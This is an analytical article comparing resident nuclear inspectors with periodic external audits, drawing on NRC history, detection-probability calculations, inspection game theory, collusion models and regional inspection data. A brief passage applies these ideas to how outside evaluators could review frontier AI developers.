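# Resident inspectors and embedded overseers compared with periodic external audits

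## What resident inspectors and periodic auditors do

A resident inspector works for an outside overseer, usually a government agency, but has a permanent desk at the site the agency oversees. A periodic audit is an examination by outsiders who visit for a limited time, at set intervals or after some trigger. Governments use both to monitor industries where a hidden fault can hurt many people. The choice between them now matters for artificial intelligence too, since in autumn 2026 AI companies signed the first agreements to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

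Much of the evidence comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. It began with only visiting inspectors, added residents in the late 1970s, and has used both since. A much smaller agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, keeps resident inspectors at several sites of the US nuclear weapons complex, where it can recommend changes but cannot order them. Outside the nuclear field, US Department of Agriculture inspectors are present in slaughterhouses whenever the line is running, and federal examiners keep offices inside the largest American banks.

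### Five ways in which they differ

The obvious difference is that resident inspectors spend more time on site. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980) reported in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* that senior residents spent about 95 per cent of their working time at their plants in the first year of the NRC's programme. Regional inspectors, who travel from the agency's regional offices, had historically spent about a quarter of their working time inspecting. Even so, an operating reactor with no resident typically got two visits a month, of two to five days each.

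Inspectors who spend more time at a site tend to have more access to it, but not always. A resident can walk into the control room on a hunch and return the next morning, while a visitor sees only what happens that week. However, the law can give visitors the same access rights as residents, as US law does for many NRC visitors, and a company could confine a resident to an office and provide only documents.

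The NRC employs and pays both its resident and regional inspectors, though it recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. A financial auditor, probably the most familiar kind of periodic auditor, is paid by the company whose books he or she examines. The NRC publishes its inspection reports, whereas a financial auditor publishes a short opinion and keeps the working papers private. NRC inspectors of either kind don't give orders to a plant's operators, but their agency can fine a company or shut down a reactor, while a financial auditor can refuse to sign an opinion.

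These features can vary independently, which complicates any comparison. If a site with resident inspectors does better than one without, the reason may be the time inspectors spend there, their access to the site, or the use of fines.

Purely resident or purely periodic systems are also hard to find. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the new NRC programme in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) and concluded that residents should complement the regional system, not replace it, because an inspector who sees many plants can compare them. The NRC of that period also had a third layer, its Performance Appraisal Teams, which reported to headquarters, inspected plants in every region, and were responsible for evaluating the agency's own inspectors, including their objectivity. Greher and colleagues conceded that by early 1980 the teams had not yet tried to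 assess objectivity directly.

### How the NRC came to station residents

Until the late 1970s the agency worked on the principle that safety "cannot be inspected into a plant". The owner was responsible for safety, and inspectors checked that the owner had a sound system of quality control and followed it. Volgenau (1977), the head of the inspection office, wrote in *NRC Inspection Alternatives*, a proposal to the commissioners, that inspectors spent about 25 per cent of their time on site and most of the rest on preparation, evaluation and write-ups at the regional office. Even at the plant, regional inspectors spent only about a fifth of their time watching work and the rest on documents, so observation took up roughly a twentieth of their working time.

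In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial in which two inspectors moved closer to the four reactor sites they covered between them. The trial ran until late 1976. The inspectors spent more time on site and knew their plants better, and the agency learned of problems sooner. The evaluators found no clear evidence that the inspectors had lost their objectivity, but two inspectors are too few to show much. The trial also did not test the arrangement the NRC later adopted, in which an inspector works permanently at a single plant, because both men lived near a cluster of plants and neither was based at one.

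Volgenau's paper set out five options, with projections for the fiscal year 1981.

| Option | Inspection staff | Cost ($ million) | Hours on site (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors only, as before | 925 | 43.1 | 175 |
| Inspectors living near clusters of sites | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220 |
| Full-time residents at each site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375 |
| Round-the-clock presence at operating reactors | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825 |
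| Full-time residents, plus an inspector always in the control room | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320 |

Volgenau chose full-time residents over round-the-clock presence, even though, by his figures, each extra hour on site cost about $60 in the move from regional inspectors to residents and only about $25 in the further move to round-the-clock presence. He argued that little of significance happened outside the day shift, that one full-time inspector could cover all the key events, and that a highly qualified person would have no challenging work at night. He expected residents to increase direct observation and measurement eightfold, and round-the-clock presence to add only modestly to that. His argument is reasonable for routine work but weaker for accidents, and the one at Three Mile Island two years later began at four in the morning.

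The same paper said full-time residency carried the greatest risk of lost objectivity, a concern a House committee also raised. GAO's more basic complaint was that the study behind the decision used "very subjective criteria" and that the NRC had no definitive way to measure whether inspection worked. So the NRC chose residents largely for the hours and observation they would provide, although nobody had shown that they caught more problems.

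President Carter asked the NRC in April 1977 to station resident inspectors at power reactors, and the commissioners approved the plan that June. The NRC received funding in July 1978 and was due to have 22 residents on site by the end of September. Eight had arrived by then, and 18 by the end of the year. The next target was 49 residents by 30 September 1979, but the NRC had 40: 28 at operating reactors, 10 at construction sites and 2 at fuel facilities. Greher and colleagues attributed the shortfall to logistical and administrative problems and to the response to Three Mile Island, which had diverted staff.

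The accident also led the NRC to plan for more resident inspectors. In July 1979 the commissioners decided on a minimum of two residents at most sites, partly to get more direct observation. The agency also thought that having a colleague on site was the best protection against an inspector coming to side with the company. It raised its staffing goal for September 1980 from about 75 residents to 157, when 57 were in place. In March 1980 the NRC's chairman told the Senate that residents were working at 53 reactor sites, 40 of them operating (NRC, 1980). Every operating site had residents by 1981, according to Lochbaum (2014) in *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised the agency.

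Growth at that speed weakened the regional offices, because most senior residents had been experienced regional inspectors. It also left some residents spending more than 15 per cent of their time fetching mail from post offices 15 to 25 miles away. On average, residents spent about 53 per cent of their hours on inspection, slightly below the target of 56 per cent but about double the regional figure. GAO found that the agency had mostly assigned them routine, periodic checks of records. Visiting inspectors could have done this work, and one resident complained that many of the procedures were of a "cookbook nature" and left no time to follow up what looked wrong.

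### A resident's working week

The NRC had about 150 residents in December 2022, with at least two for each plant, and it limits each resident to seven years at one plant. Residents spend part of their week on what the agency calls plant status, keeping up with the condition of the plant without formally inspecting anything. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual in force since July, allows 804 hours a year for this at a site with two reactors, or about 15 hours a week shared among the residents.

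A resident typically starts in the control room, looking for lit alarms, valves or pumps in an unexpected position, and readings that have drifted since the last visit, and then checks whether the operators have noticed them too. Residents pay special attention to leaks of reactor coolant, because a rise in unexplained leakage can mean that a pipe or vessel is degrading. They follow the trend closely once this leakage passes a tenth of a gallon a minute. Several times a week they read the operators' logs and compare them with what they saw on the panels. They also attend plant meetings, such as the plan-of-the-day meeting and the shift handover, mainly to learn which jobs carry the most risk and are worth going to see.

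Residents inspect equipment on walkdowns, which are tours of the plant on foot. The guidance points them to areas they have not entered during other inspections, and to vaults and rooms that open only when the reactor is shut down for refuelling. They look for corrosion, standing water, loose anchor bolts, scaffolding that could block a safety system, signs of tampering, and workers too tired for duty. Sometimes a resident accompanies an operator, which is a good way to learn of unrecorded workarounds.

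Every nuclear plant keeps a corrective action system in which staff record the problems they find, from a dripping valve to a missed test. Resident inspectors are supposed to screen every entry and look for recurring faults. They also compare the problems that NRC inspectors have noticed with those the company has recorded, which requires independent knowledge of the plant. If inspectors keep seeing problems that are missing from the records, the company's threshold for reporting them is too high.

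Under the same guidance, a resident who needs more than about half an hour on a single issue should switch to a formal inspection procedure. Work below that limit does not have to appear in any inspection report. For example, a resident might get a misplaced ladder removed by mentioning it to a shift manager, which is useful but leaves no public record. Counts of published findings therefore miss some of what residents do, and the reports don't show how much.

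When something goes wrong, the resident gives the agency its first assessment. Early residents took calls at home when a reactor tripped at night, drove in, and told headquarters whether the problem was serious. Because residents can be called in this way, the NRC does not need a night shift. In 1979 the plan was for residents to work the main day shift, from 8:00 to 4:30, with spot checks at other times, and GAO estimated that 24-hour coverage would take five or six inspectors per plant. Residents still come in on some nights and weekends, but a plant probably has no inspector on site for most of the week's 168 hours, even though its oversight is called "continuous".

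Residents' role in an emergency was at first unclear. GAO gave the example of an inspector who sees a safety valve open that should be shut, and found no uniform view within the NRC on whether the inspector should stay silent, give advice or give an order. Current practice leans towards restraint, and the manual refers residents to guidance on control-room conduct during events that was written to keep the NRC from intruding on the operators' response.

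### From a concern to a coloured finding

The formal part of the job is the baseline inspection, the minimum set of inspections that every operating reactor site receives. Before the latest revision, it took 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two pressurised-water reactors, according to a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Each inspection procedure covers one subject and sets how many samples to take.

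Resident inspectors cover the subjects that benefit from being on site. They check that standby safety systems have their valves and breakers in the right position, that fire doors and sprinklers are in order, that the plant is ready for a storm, and that the company has weighed the risk before taking equipment out of service. They also judge whether a damaged component can still do its job, and they watch tests and refuelling outages. Regional inspectors cover the specialist subjects: radiation protection, emergency planning, security, engineering design and the requalification of operators. A regional team also reviews the corrective action programme as a whole. In 2026 the commissioners kept that review but put it on a three-year cycle. Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* gives the new team size as two, down from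 four.

The division of work between resident and regional inspectors is changing. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners dropped five of the residents' procedures and moved the important parts into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary. The change was part of a package that cuts baseline hours by 38 per cent but leaves two residents at each plant. The NRC plans to fill some of the residents' freed time by having them join regional inspections. Residents also depend on the specialists, but in an inspector general's survey that Lochbaum reported, only 52 per cent of residents felt that they got timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions.

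Suppose a resident inspector finds a valve shut on a backup pump that should have been ready to run. The inspector first asks whether the company fell short of a requirement or standard that it could reasonably have met. If so, the NRC calls this a performance deficiency and screens it to decide whether it is "more than minor". The company must also correct minor violations, but the NRC does not ordinarily record them as findings. If the deficiency is more than minor, analysts use the significance determination process to estimate how much it added to the risk of an accident, or apply set criteria in fields such as security where such estimates do not work well. Each finding receives a colour: green for very low safety significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. Nearly all findings are green, but any colour above green can bring the plant extra inspections.

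The screen for minor matters is the weak point. King acknowledged that inspectors could interpret its questions subjectively, and asked the commissioners to make it part of the significance process with a revised threshold. At least one staff member formally objected to that change. Because most findings are just above the threshold for minor matters, a small shift in how inspectors interpret it can change the totals considerably even when nothing changes at the plants.

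The NRC also records how each finding came to light. An NRC-identified finding is one that an inspector discovered, while a self-revealed finding became apparent because equipment failed or plant operation suffered. The distinction helps show what inspectors catch, because a self-revealed finding is in a sense one that everybody missed until it did some harm.

A recent inspection of the Palisades plant in Michigan shows how regional inspections work. Three senior health physicists, who specialise in radiation protection, inspected the plant between 23 February and 20 March 2026. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) records two green findings, both involving violations of NRC requirements. The agency treated them as non-cited violations, as it usually does with green findings, so the company did not receive a formal notice of violation. The inspectors discussed the results with the company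 on 12 August, and the NRC sent its letter on 31 August, giving the company 30 days to contest it. The public report came more than five months after the inspection ended, though the company may have learned of the problems sooner.

### The right of entry

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the company to provide resident inspectors with an office on site, including heat, light, power and cleaning. The office must be convenient to the plant, have full access to it, and give the inspector "visual and acoustic privacy", according to an archived NRC copy of the rule. Privacy matters because residents take safety complaints from plant workers, who may not want their managers to see them visit. The NRC provides its own furniture, supplies and communication equipment.

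The rule gives residents, and other inspectors whom the regional office names as likely to visit, "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". They must still identify themselves and follow the plant's controls for security, radiation and personal safety. At power reactors, the company must ensure that its employees and contractors do not tell others at the site that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* carried both provisions in January 2025, and a CustomsMobile copy had the same wording in February 2026.

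The ban on announcements addresses a weakness of inspection visits that GAO described in 1979. NRC officials told GAO that surprise made little difference to a regional inspection, since managers could generally predict the date and an inspector might need half an hour to get through the gate. A resident inspector is already inside, but a phone call from the guardhouse or the next building would still give a crew time to tidy up. The ban makes the company responsible for preventing that call.

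The phrase "immediate unfettered access" has needed interpreting. One plant owner told the NRC that an inspector who arrived unannounced outside working hours might have to wait while the plant called in an escort, a "minor delay" that the owner thought consistent with the rule. Because the NRC's regional offices were concerned about access, the agency's lawyers issued guidance on what the phrase meant.

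## What each form of oversight can detect in theory

Even with unfettered access, an inspector can only catch a fault that is present, or has left traces, while he or she is on site. Suppose that auditors come once every T days and stay for a days, and that an unsafe condition, such as a disabled alarm, starts at a random time and lasts d days. The condition overlaps with the audit if it starts at any point from d days before the auditors arrive until they leave. That window is d + a days long, so the chance of an overlap is (d + a)/T, provided d + a is at most T. If the auditors notice an overlapping condition with probability p, their chance of catching it is:

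p(d + a)/T

If auditors visit for two weeks once a year (a = 14, T = 365) and notice 80 per cent of the conditions present during their visit, their chance of catching a condition that lasts ten days is 0.8 × 24/365, or about 5 per cent. A far less thorough resident, with a 5 per cent chance of noticing the condition on any one day, would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, chance of catching it over ten days on site. The resident would need a daily chance of about half a per cent to match the auditors.

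Auditors are more likely to catch a hidden defect that lasts two years than a resident who lacks the specialist skill to recognise it. Two audits take place in that time, and the chance that both miss the defect is 0.2 × 0.2, so the auditors catch it 96 per cent of the time. The resident may never notice it. Even a one in ten thousand chance of noticing it each day adds up to only about 5 per cent over 500 working days. The corrosion of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio was a slow, hidden defect of roughly this kind.

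Residents are better at catching brief conditions that a generalist can see, while audits are better at catching lasting defects that take a specialist to recognise. Both should eventually find a lasting, obvious fault, but the resident will find it much sooner. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each working day, a resident takes 20 working days on average, compared with nearly nine months for the annual audit. Neither is likely to catch a brief condition that only a specialist would recognise.

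### How much the assumptions matter

The resident's 40 per cent depends heavily on each day bringing an independent chance of detection. If the resident instead walks the same route every day, and 5 per cent of conditions lie along it, the resident sees those on the first day and never sees the others. The chance of catching a random condition is then still 5 per cent after ten days, no better than the audit. In a milder case, the resident has a 10 per cent daily chance of noticing each of half the conditions and no chance of noticing the rest, which gives 33 per cent over ten days. The advantage of being there every day therefore comes from looking at different things on different days, which is a good reason for the NRC to send its residents to areas they have not entered during other inspections. Likewise, if the second audit team works from the first team's checklist and misses the same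 things, the audits' 96 per cent falls back to 80.

The resident's chance of detection also depends on working hours. Ten calendar days contain about seven working days, which cuts the chance from 40 to 30 per cent. A resident on the day shift has almost no chance of seeing something that happens only at night.

The formula overstates auditors' chance of detecting a condition when they overlap with it only briefly, because it applies the full 80 per cent even to a single afternoon. It also understates their chance by treating a condition as undetectable once it ends, although auditors read records. If a ten-day condition leaves a log entry that would still alert an auditor 90 days later, d is in effect 100 and the chance of catching it rises from 5 to 25 per cent. This increase depends on a person or an instrument having recorded the condition.

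An agency could also get some of the benefit of a resident inspector by splitting up its visits. Fourteen one-day visits spread evenly over the year would have a 42 per cent chance of overlapping with a ten-day condition, compared with 7 per cent for a single two-week visit. A one-day visit is bound to be more superficial, but splitting detects more as long as each visit has at least a one-in-eight chance of noticing a condition that is present.

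NRC inspectors visited plants often even before the agency had residents. A three-day visit every 15 days, roughly the old schedule, has a 13/15 (87 per cent) chance of overlapping with a ten-day condition. Inspectors were therefore often on site at the right time, but they mostly read documents. For conditions lasting a week or more, residents probably helped more by watching the plant than by being on site more often. Being on site more often would have mattered more for a one-day condition, which the old schedule had only a 27 per cent chance of overlapping.

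### When the company can predict the visit

The formula also assumes that the timing of the condition is unrelated to the timing of the audit. That is reasonable for a corroding pipe, but not for a company that knows when the auditors are coming and wants to hide something from them. Game theorists study this problem through inspection games. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

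In the classic version, due to Melvin Dresher, an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover. The company being inspected can count the visits and breaks the rules in at most one period. A visit is certain to catch the violation, but only if it falls in that period. If the inspector always comes in June, the company breaks the rules in another month and is never caught, so the inspector does better to choose the month at random.

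*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for how much better the inspector can do. With one visit in twelve months, and a penalty for getting caught equal to the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector should visit with probability 1/13 in each of the first eleven months and 2/13 in the last. If the inspector can commit to this lottery in advance, the company complies for as long as a visit remains. After the last visit, the company no longer risks getting caught. The table applies the formula to different numbers of visits.

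| Visits in twelve months | Chance that they run out early and the company breaks the rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 12 | 0% |

Random timing therefore helps little if the company knows that only one visit is due. The remedy is to keep some chance of another visit, however recent the last one was. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied a different model, in which the quality of a firm's work drifts up or down depending on its effort, and the firm cares about its reputation, which each inspection updates. They found that an inspector who cares mainly about incentives should keep the chance of a visit the same at every moment. Fixed dates invite what they call "window dressing", a burst of effort before the visit and little after it.

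They also found a case for fixed dates. An inspector who mainly wants to learn the state of the firm should wait until enough could have changed to justify a visit, and random visits sometimes come too soon. Their example is the routine check US rules require for aircraft every 400 to 600 flight hours. Where both aims matter, the best policy gives each firm a "holiday" from inspections after a visit, inspects some firms as soon as it ends, and inspects the rest at random from then on. This seems a sensible model for ordinary safety work, but it would be a worse fit for a company that could do serious harm during the holiday.

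Nursing homes in the United States show the predicted behaviour. Inspectors usually arrive unannounced, but managers can guess the schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that making visits unpredictable would produce a modest gain in effort, equal to that from making visits 10 per cent more frequent, with little loss of information. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes raise staffing and admit fewer patients in response to an inspection, and that nearly all these changes end with the inspection. The ratings still predicted which homes were better. An audit that sites prepare for may therefore rank them correctly while making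 all of them look better than they are.

More frequent visits can lead to more concealment if they follow a pattern. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on enforcement against the sale of hake, a fish. Researchers varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited, and used mystery shoppers to see what vendors did. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule, apparently because those vendors had the most chance to learn the pattern.

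With a resident inspector, a company has no inspection date to prepare for. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who can inspect in every period deters every violation, but only because the model assumes that each inspection is certain to detect a violation. If a one-day violation has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, a company that weighs only gains and losses would refrain only if the penalty were more than 19 times the gain. If the violation lasts ten days on site, the chance rises to 40 per cent, and a penalty of one and a half times the gain would be enough. Continuous presence therefore deters long violations much better than short ones, and it works best when the agency can impose large penalties.

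The company also soon learns a resident's habits, such as when they arrive, which routes they take and what they tend to ask about. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) describes a related problem on public transport. Uniformed ticket inspectors deter more fare dodging because passengers can see them, but this also helps passengers avoid them. Inspectors in plain clothes may catch more offenders but deter fewer. Residents are like the uniformed inspectors, but they can restore some surprise by varying their hours and routes.

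The same choices arise for AI companies. Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers ad hoc reviews, fixed schedules, reviews triggered by events, and unannounced spot checks at random times. Fixed schedules make results easier to compare over time, and event triggers cover changes between scheduled reviews. But under the proposal, the developer has to tell the evaluators when a trigger occurs, and they may disagree about whether it calls for a review. Triggers that the developer must report are weakest when it has something to hide, and random spot checks avoid this problem because their timing doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation.

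### Collusion between inspector and company

So far we have assumed that inspectors report everything they notice. If a resident has decided to overlook something, the extra days add nothing, because the resident will overlook it on all ten. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper behind a model published in 1986, analysed how this can happen when everybody acts rationally.

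His model has three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one of his examples, a worker makes parts, an engineer samples them for faults, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the engineer and the worker cannot make side deals, the owner's problem is easy. A fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the owner can pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

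Now suppose that the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Each reported fault costs the worker money, so the worker gains from a clean report, while an engineer on a fixed salary loses nothing by writing one. Both gain if they share the benefit, so the engineer always reports few faults, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer at all. Tirole calls this example extreme. If the owner later observes something that reflects the true quality of the parts, the engineer's pay can depend on it. For a nuclear inspector, pay could depend on self-revealed findings, since these expose faults that the inspector had not reported.

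The rewards are rarely money, because a bribe can become evidence. Tirole's examples include jobs that defence contractors give to officials they have dealt with, workers sparing their foreman strikes and complaints, and mutual affection and respect. No court would enforce such an exchange, so it relies largely on both sides expecting to deal with each other again, and it becomes easier the longer they expect to work together. A long career with the principal gives the supervisor a reason to stay loyal to the principal instead, but Tirole thinks this is usually weaker, because the agent knows much of what the supervisor saw and the principal does not. Tirole admitted that his evidence was thin. It came partly from the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers.

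If an agency pays its inspectors itself, as the NRC does, the company does not control their salaries. Under the model, however, a fixed salary gives an inspector no reason to turn down a favour. A bonus for each finding would give inspectors a reason, but if a finding costs the company $500,000, the company could outbid any smaller bonus. Large bonuses would tempt inspectors to exaggerate trivial faults. It is probably more practical to restrict what the company can offer inspectors, particularly jobs after they leave the agency.

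Tirole suggested making supervisors change agents fairly often and using independent outsiders. Auditors and consultants deal with each firm only briefly, so they have little to trade, though he noted that they often have limited access to information. A visiting team also makes it riskier for a resident to stay silent, since the team may find what the resident left out. But someone must then check the team, and Tirole pointed out that police forces set up to check the police have not solved that problem anywhere.

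Whether a second check can detect collusion depends on the form the collusion takes. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes supervisors who misreport what they saw from those who agree in advance to stop looking. A second team can check a false report against the plant itself. But a resident inspector who did not look has written nothing false, so the team would also need to know where the resident went.

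*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) showed that in a simple three-level model, collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, which in this literature means evidence that others can verify. A photograph of a closed valve is hard evidence, while a resident's impression that a crew has become careless is soft, though it may be more valuable and is the sort of thing a resident is there to notice. The judgement that a fault is too minor to record is also soft, so an inspector can easily do a favour this way without anyone noticing.

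Tirole's model best fits deliberate deals between an inspector and the company. An inspector may also sincerely come to share the company's outlook after years of working beside capable people, and penalties for taking favours would do little to prevent that. Moving the inspector or sending a second one would help in either case.

### How long a posting should last

Moving inspectors has a drawback, because a new resident does not yet know the plant. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative and not based on measurement. Suppose that a resident's knowledge after t years is 1 − e^(−t), so that a resident knows about 63 per cent of what matters after one year and 86 per cent after two. Suppose also that candour, the willingness to report what the resident sees, starts at 1 and declines as e^(−t/8), to 88 per cent after one year and 61 per cent after four. If a resident's value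 is knowledge multiplied by candour, it peaks when e^t = 9, at about 2.2 years.

Moving the resident at that point would be a mistake, because the replacement would start from zero. The agency cares about the resident's average value over the whole posting, including the early months of learning. That average rises as long as the resident's current value exceeds it, and it peaks at 0.57 when the agency rotates residents after about 4.4 years.

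| Assumption | Year in which a resident is most valuable | Best length of posting (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Candour fades faster, as e^(−t/3) | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Candour fades more slowly, as e^(−t/20) | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Learning takes twice as long, as 1 − e^(−t/2) | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Candour never falls below half | 3.0 | 7.4 |

The best posting length varies almost threefold across these cases, and if candour did not fade at all there would be no reason to rotate anybody. To set the limit well, an agency therefore needs to know how fast candour fades, which is hard to measure. But a moderate error in the limit makes little difference. In the base case, any posting between three and seven years comes within about 5 per cent of the best average, so the calculation gives no strong reason to object to the NRC's seven-year limit. A two-year posting is about 14 per cent worse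 than the best, because the resident spends too much of it learning.

Multiplying knowledge by candour assumes that a fully co-opted resident is worthless, although such a person might still report an immediate danger that also threatened the company. The calculation also omits the costs of moving a family and recruiting a successor, which favour longer postings. An agency with two residents at a site can stagger their terms. If each stays 4.4 years and they arrive 2.2 years apart, one of them always has at least 2.2 years' experience of the plant, and the newer one can look at both the plant and the other resident with fresh eyes.

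## What inspection records and natural experiments show

Theory cannot tell us how often inspectors notice real faults. The NRC's records are the obvious place to look, because the agency has inspected about a hundred reactors under one system since 2000. Every operating site has had resident inspectors since 1981, so the records contain no plants without them for comparison and offer only indirect evidence. The most interesting evidence comes from 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors away from the plants for much of the time.

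### Safer plants with almost the same inspection hours

The NRC's current system, the Reactor Oversight Process, began in April 2000 with about 2,165 baseline inspection hours a year at each site. Before the latest cuts, the figure was 2,012, or 7 per cent lower. King compared this nearly constant level of inspection with several measures of plant performance.

Precursor events, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety pump, bring a plant closer to an accident even if no harm follows. They fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Since 2020, scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, have occurred at roughly half the rate of the system's first five years, despite a slight rise towards the end of the data in 2024. Inspectors have also recorded about 70 per cent fewer findings above green each year since 2015 than before. Thirteen reactors closed and four started or restarted, but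 plant closures explain little of these declines, because the results per reactor were essentially the same.

Scrams are probably the best of these measures, because a reactor shutdown is unambiguous no matter who is watching. The fall in serious findings is harder to interpret, because the NRC changed some of its thresholds for security findings and owners modified their plants so that any given equipment failure adds less risk. The modifications made the plants safer, but they don't mean that equipment fails less often or that staff make fewer mistakes.

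The NRC's staff concluded that safer plants need less inspection. However, steady inspection may have helped make the plants safer, in which case cutting it could undo part of the gain. The trends cannot distinguish between these explanations, because inspection hours barely changed and every plant had resident inspectors. King conceded that nobody could work out from the trends exactly how many hours the agency needs, and credited the improvement to many things, including better maintenance and extra backup equipment.

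The staff ran into a similar problem when they judged individual inspection procedures. They counted the findings from each procedure, in total and per hour, and looked especially closely at procedures that rarely produced significant ones. A procedure may yield few findings because little is wrong, because crews take care over work they know an inspector will check, or because inspectors are looking in the wrong places. King acknowledged that an inspection can be valuable without a finding, but a count of findings doesn't measure that value.

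### Why a count of findings also measures the inspectors

Green findings have changed less steadily than scrams or precursor events. Self-revealed findings fell by between 25 and 50 per cent over about 20 years, depending on the years compared. NRC-identified findings fell much more steeply than self-revealed ones between 2015 and 2020, then rose more between 2021 and 2024. If plant condition were the only cause, the two counts should have moved roughly together.

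Inspectors' judgement explains much of the difference. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared the NRC's four regions from 2000 to 2012. In the table, lower-level findings are green findings and the least serious class of violation, and escalated findings are anything more serious.

| Region | Lower-level findings per reactor | Inspection hours per reactor | Lower-level findings per 1,000 hours | Escalated findings per reactor |
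|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 96.8 | 21,600 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 57.1 | 16,100 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Midwest | 131.2 | 21,100 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 153.6 | 18,900 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

Inspectors in the West recorded 2.7 times as many lower-level findings per reactor as those in the Southeast. NRC officials suggested to GAO that the western inspectors might have spent more hours looking. They had spent only about 17 per cent more hours per reactor, and inspectors in the Northeast spent the most hours but recorded far fewer findings than those in the West. GAO reported an even larger gap, of more than 3.5 times, in findings per inspection hour per reactor. That figure is too high because a region's total hours already grow with its number of reactors, so GAO in effect divided by reactors twice. The West recorded 2.3 times as many findings per hour as the Southeast.

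Two of the officials' other explanations also failed to account for the gap. Reactors in the West and the Southeast had spent almost the same time under extra oversight for poor performance, about 11 of 48 quarters each. The Western reactors were on average five years younger, so ageing equipment could not explain it.

Ownership may explain some of the regional difference in findings, because a company with several plants can pass on the lessons of a finding at one plant to the others. Such companies owned 94 per cent of reactors in the Southeast, compared with 24 per cent in the West. But ownership doesn't explain why the Midwest had more findings than the Northeast, since the Midwest also had a larger share of reactors owned by these companies.

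Some resident inspectors in the Western region offered a simpler explanation, telling GAO that their office pursued lower-level findings more aggressively than the others and that supervisors disagreed about what counted as more than minor. Regions could also combine several problems into one finding or record them separately. The number of escalated findings supports this explanation. If Western plants had been almost three times as bad as those in the Southeast, we would expect many more escalated findings there too. But the two regions had nearly the same number per reactor. Headquarters helps review these findings, which leaves less room for regional differences in practice. The Midwest's higher figure came mainly from one class of violation.

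In 2015 the NRC gave its regions guidance and training on which problems count as minor. The regions' numbers of green findings moved closer together, and the national total began to fall. King also listed a 2017 change to the rules on imposing new requirements on existing plants, and a 2019 revision of the examples inspectors use to identify minor problems. So some of the apparent improvement after 2015 came from inspectors recording fewer problems.

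Because inspectors can differ in the share of faults they record, it is risky to use the number of findings to compare forms of oversight. A plant with 100 recordable faults whose inspectors record 30 per cent of them will show 30 findings in public records, as will a plant with 50 faults whose inspectors record 60 per cent. If an agency chose stricter inspectors as residents, findings would rise, and the agency could easily attribute the increase to their being based on site rather than to their strictness.

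In a 1989 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the economist Jonathan Feinstein used NRC inspection records to estimate how many violations went unrecorded and how inspectors differ in detecting them. A violation is recorded only if the plant breaks a rule and the inspector notices. His method, called detection-controlled estimation, uses a statistical model to estimate the chance of each event from the same records.

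The method needs information that affects either the chance that a plant commits a violation or the chance that an inspector records it, but not both. If two inspectors examine the same mix of plants and one records twice as many violations, the difference must come from the inspectors. But if the agency sends its sharpest inspectors to the worst plants, the estimates will mix the effect of bad plants with the effect of good inspectors unless the model includes other information about the plants. A violation that every inspector misses leaves no mark in the records, so any estimate of the total number missed depends on the model's assumptions. The differences between inspectors are easier to estimate reliably than this total.

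### Daily inspection against a visiting team

NRC data come closest to a direct comparison in inspections of the corrective action system, the plant's own list of problems. Residents screened the list daily, residents or regional specialists followed up selected problems each year, and a visiting team reviewed the whole system every two years. A single inspection procedure covered all of this work.

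King's staff looked at ten years of results. Inspectors had recorded 972 findings under that procedure, more than under any other. Twelve were white, and the biennial team had found none of them. The staff concluded that inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in daily inspections and annual follow-ups, and recommended ending the routine team visits.

This favours frequent inspection, but only weakly. If the teams made one in five white findings over the long run, there would still be a 7 per cent chance (0.8¹²) of seeing none among 12. The comparison also needs to account for the hours each kind of inspection took, since a team that comes once every two years has much less time to find anything.

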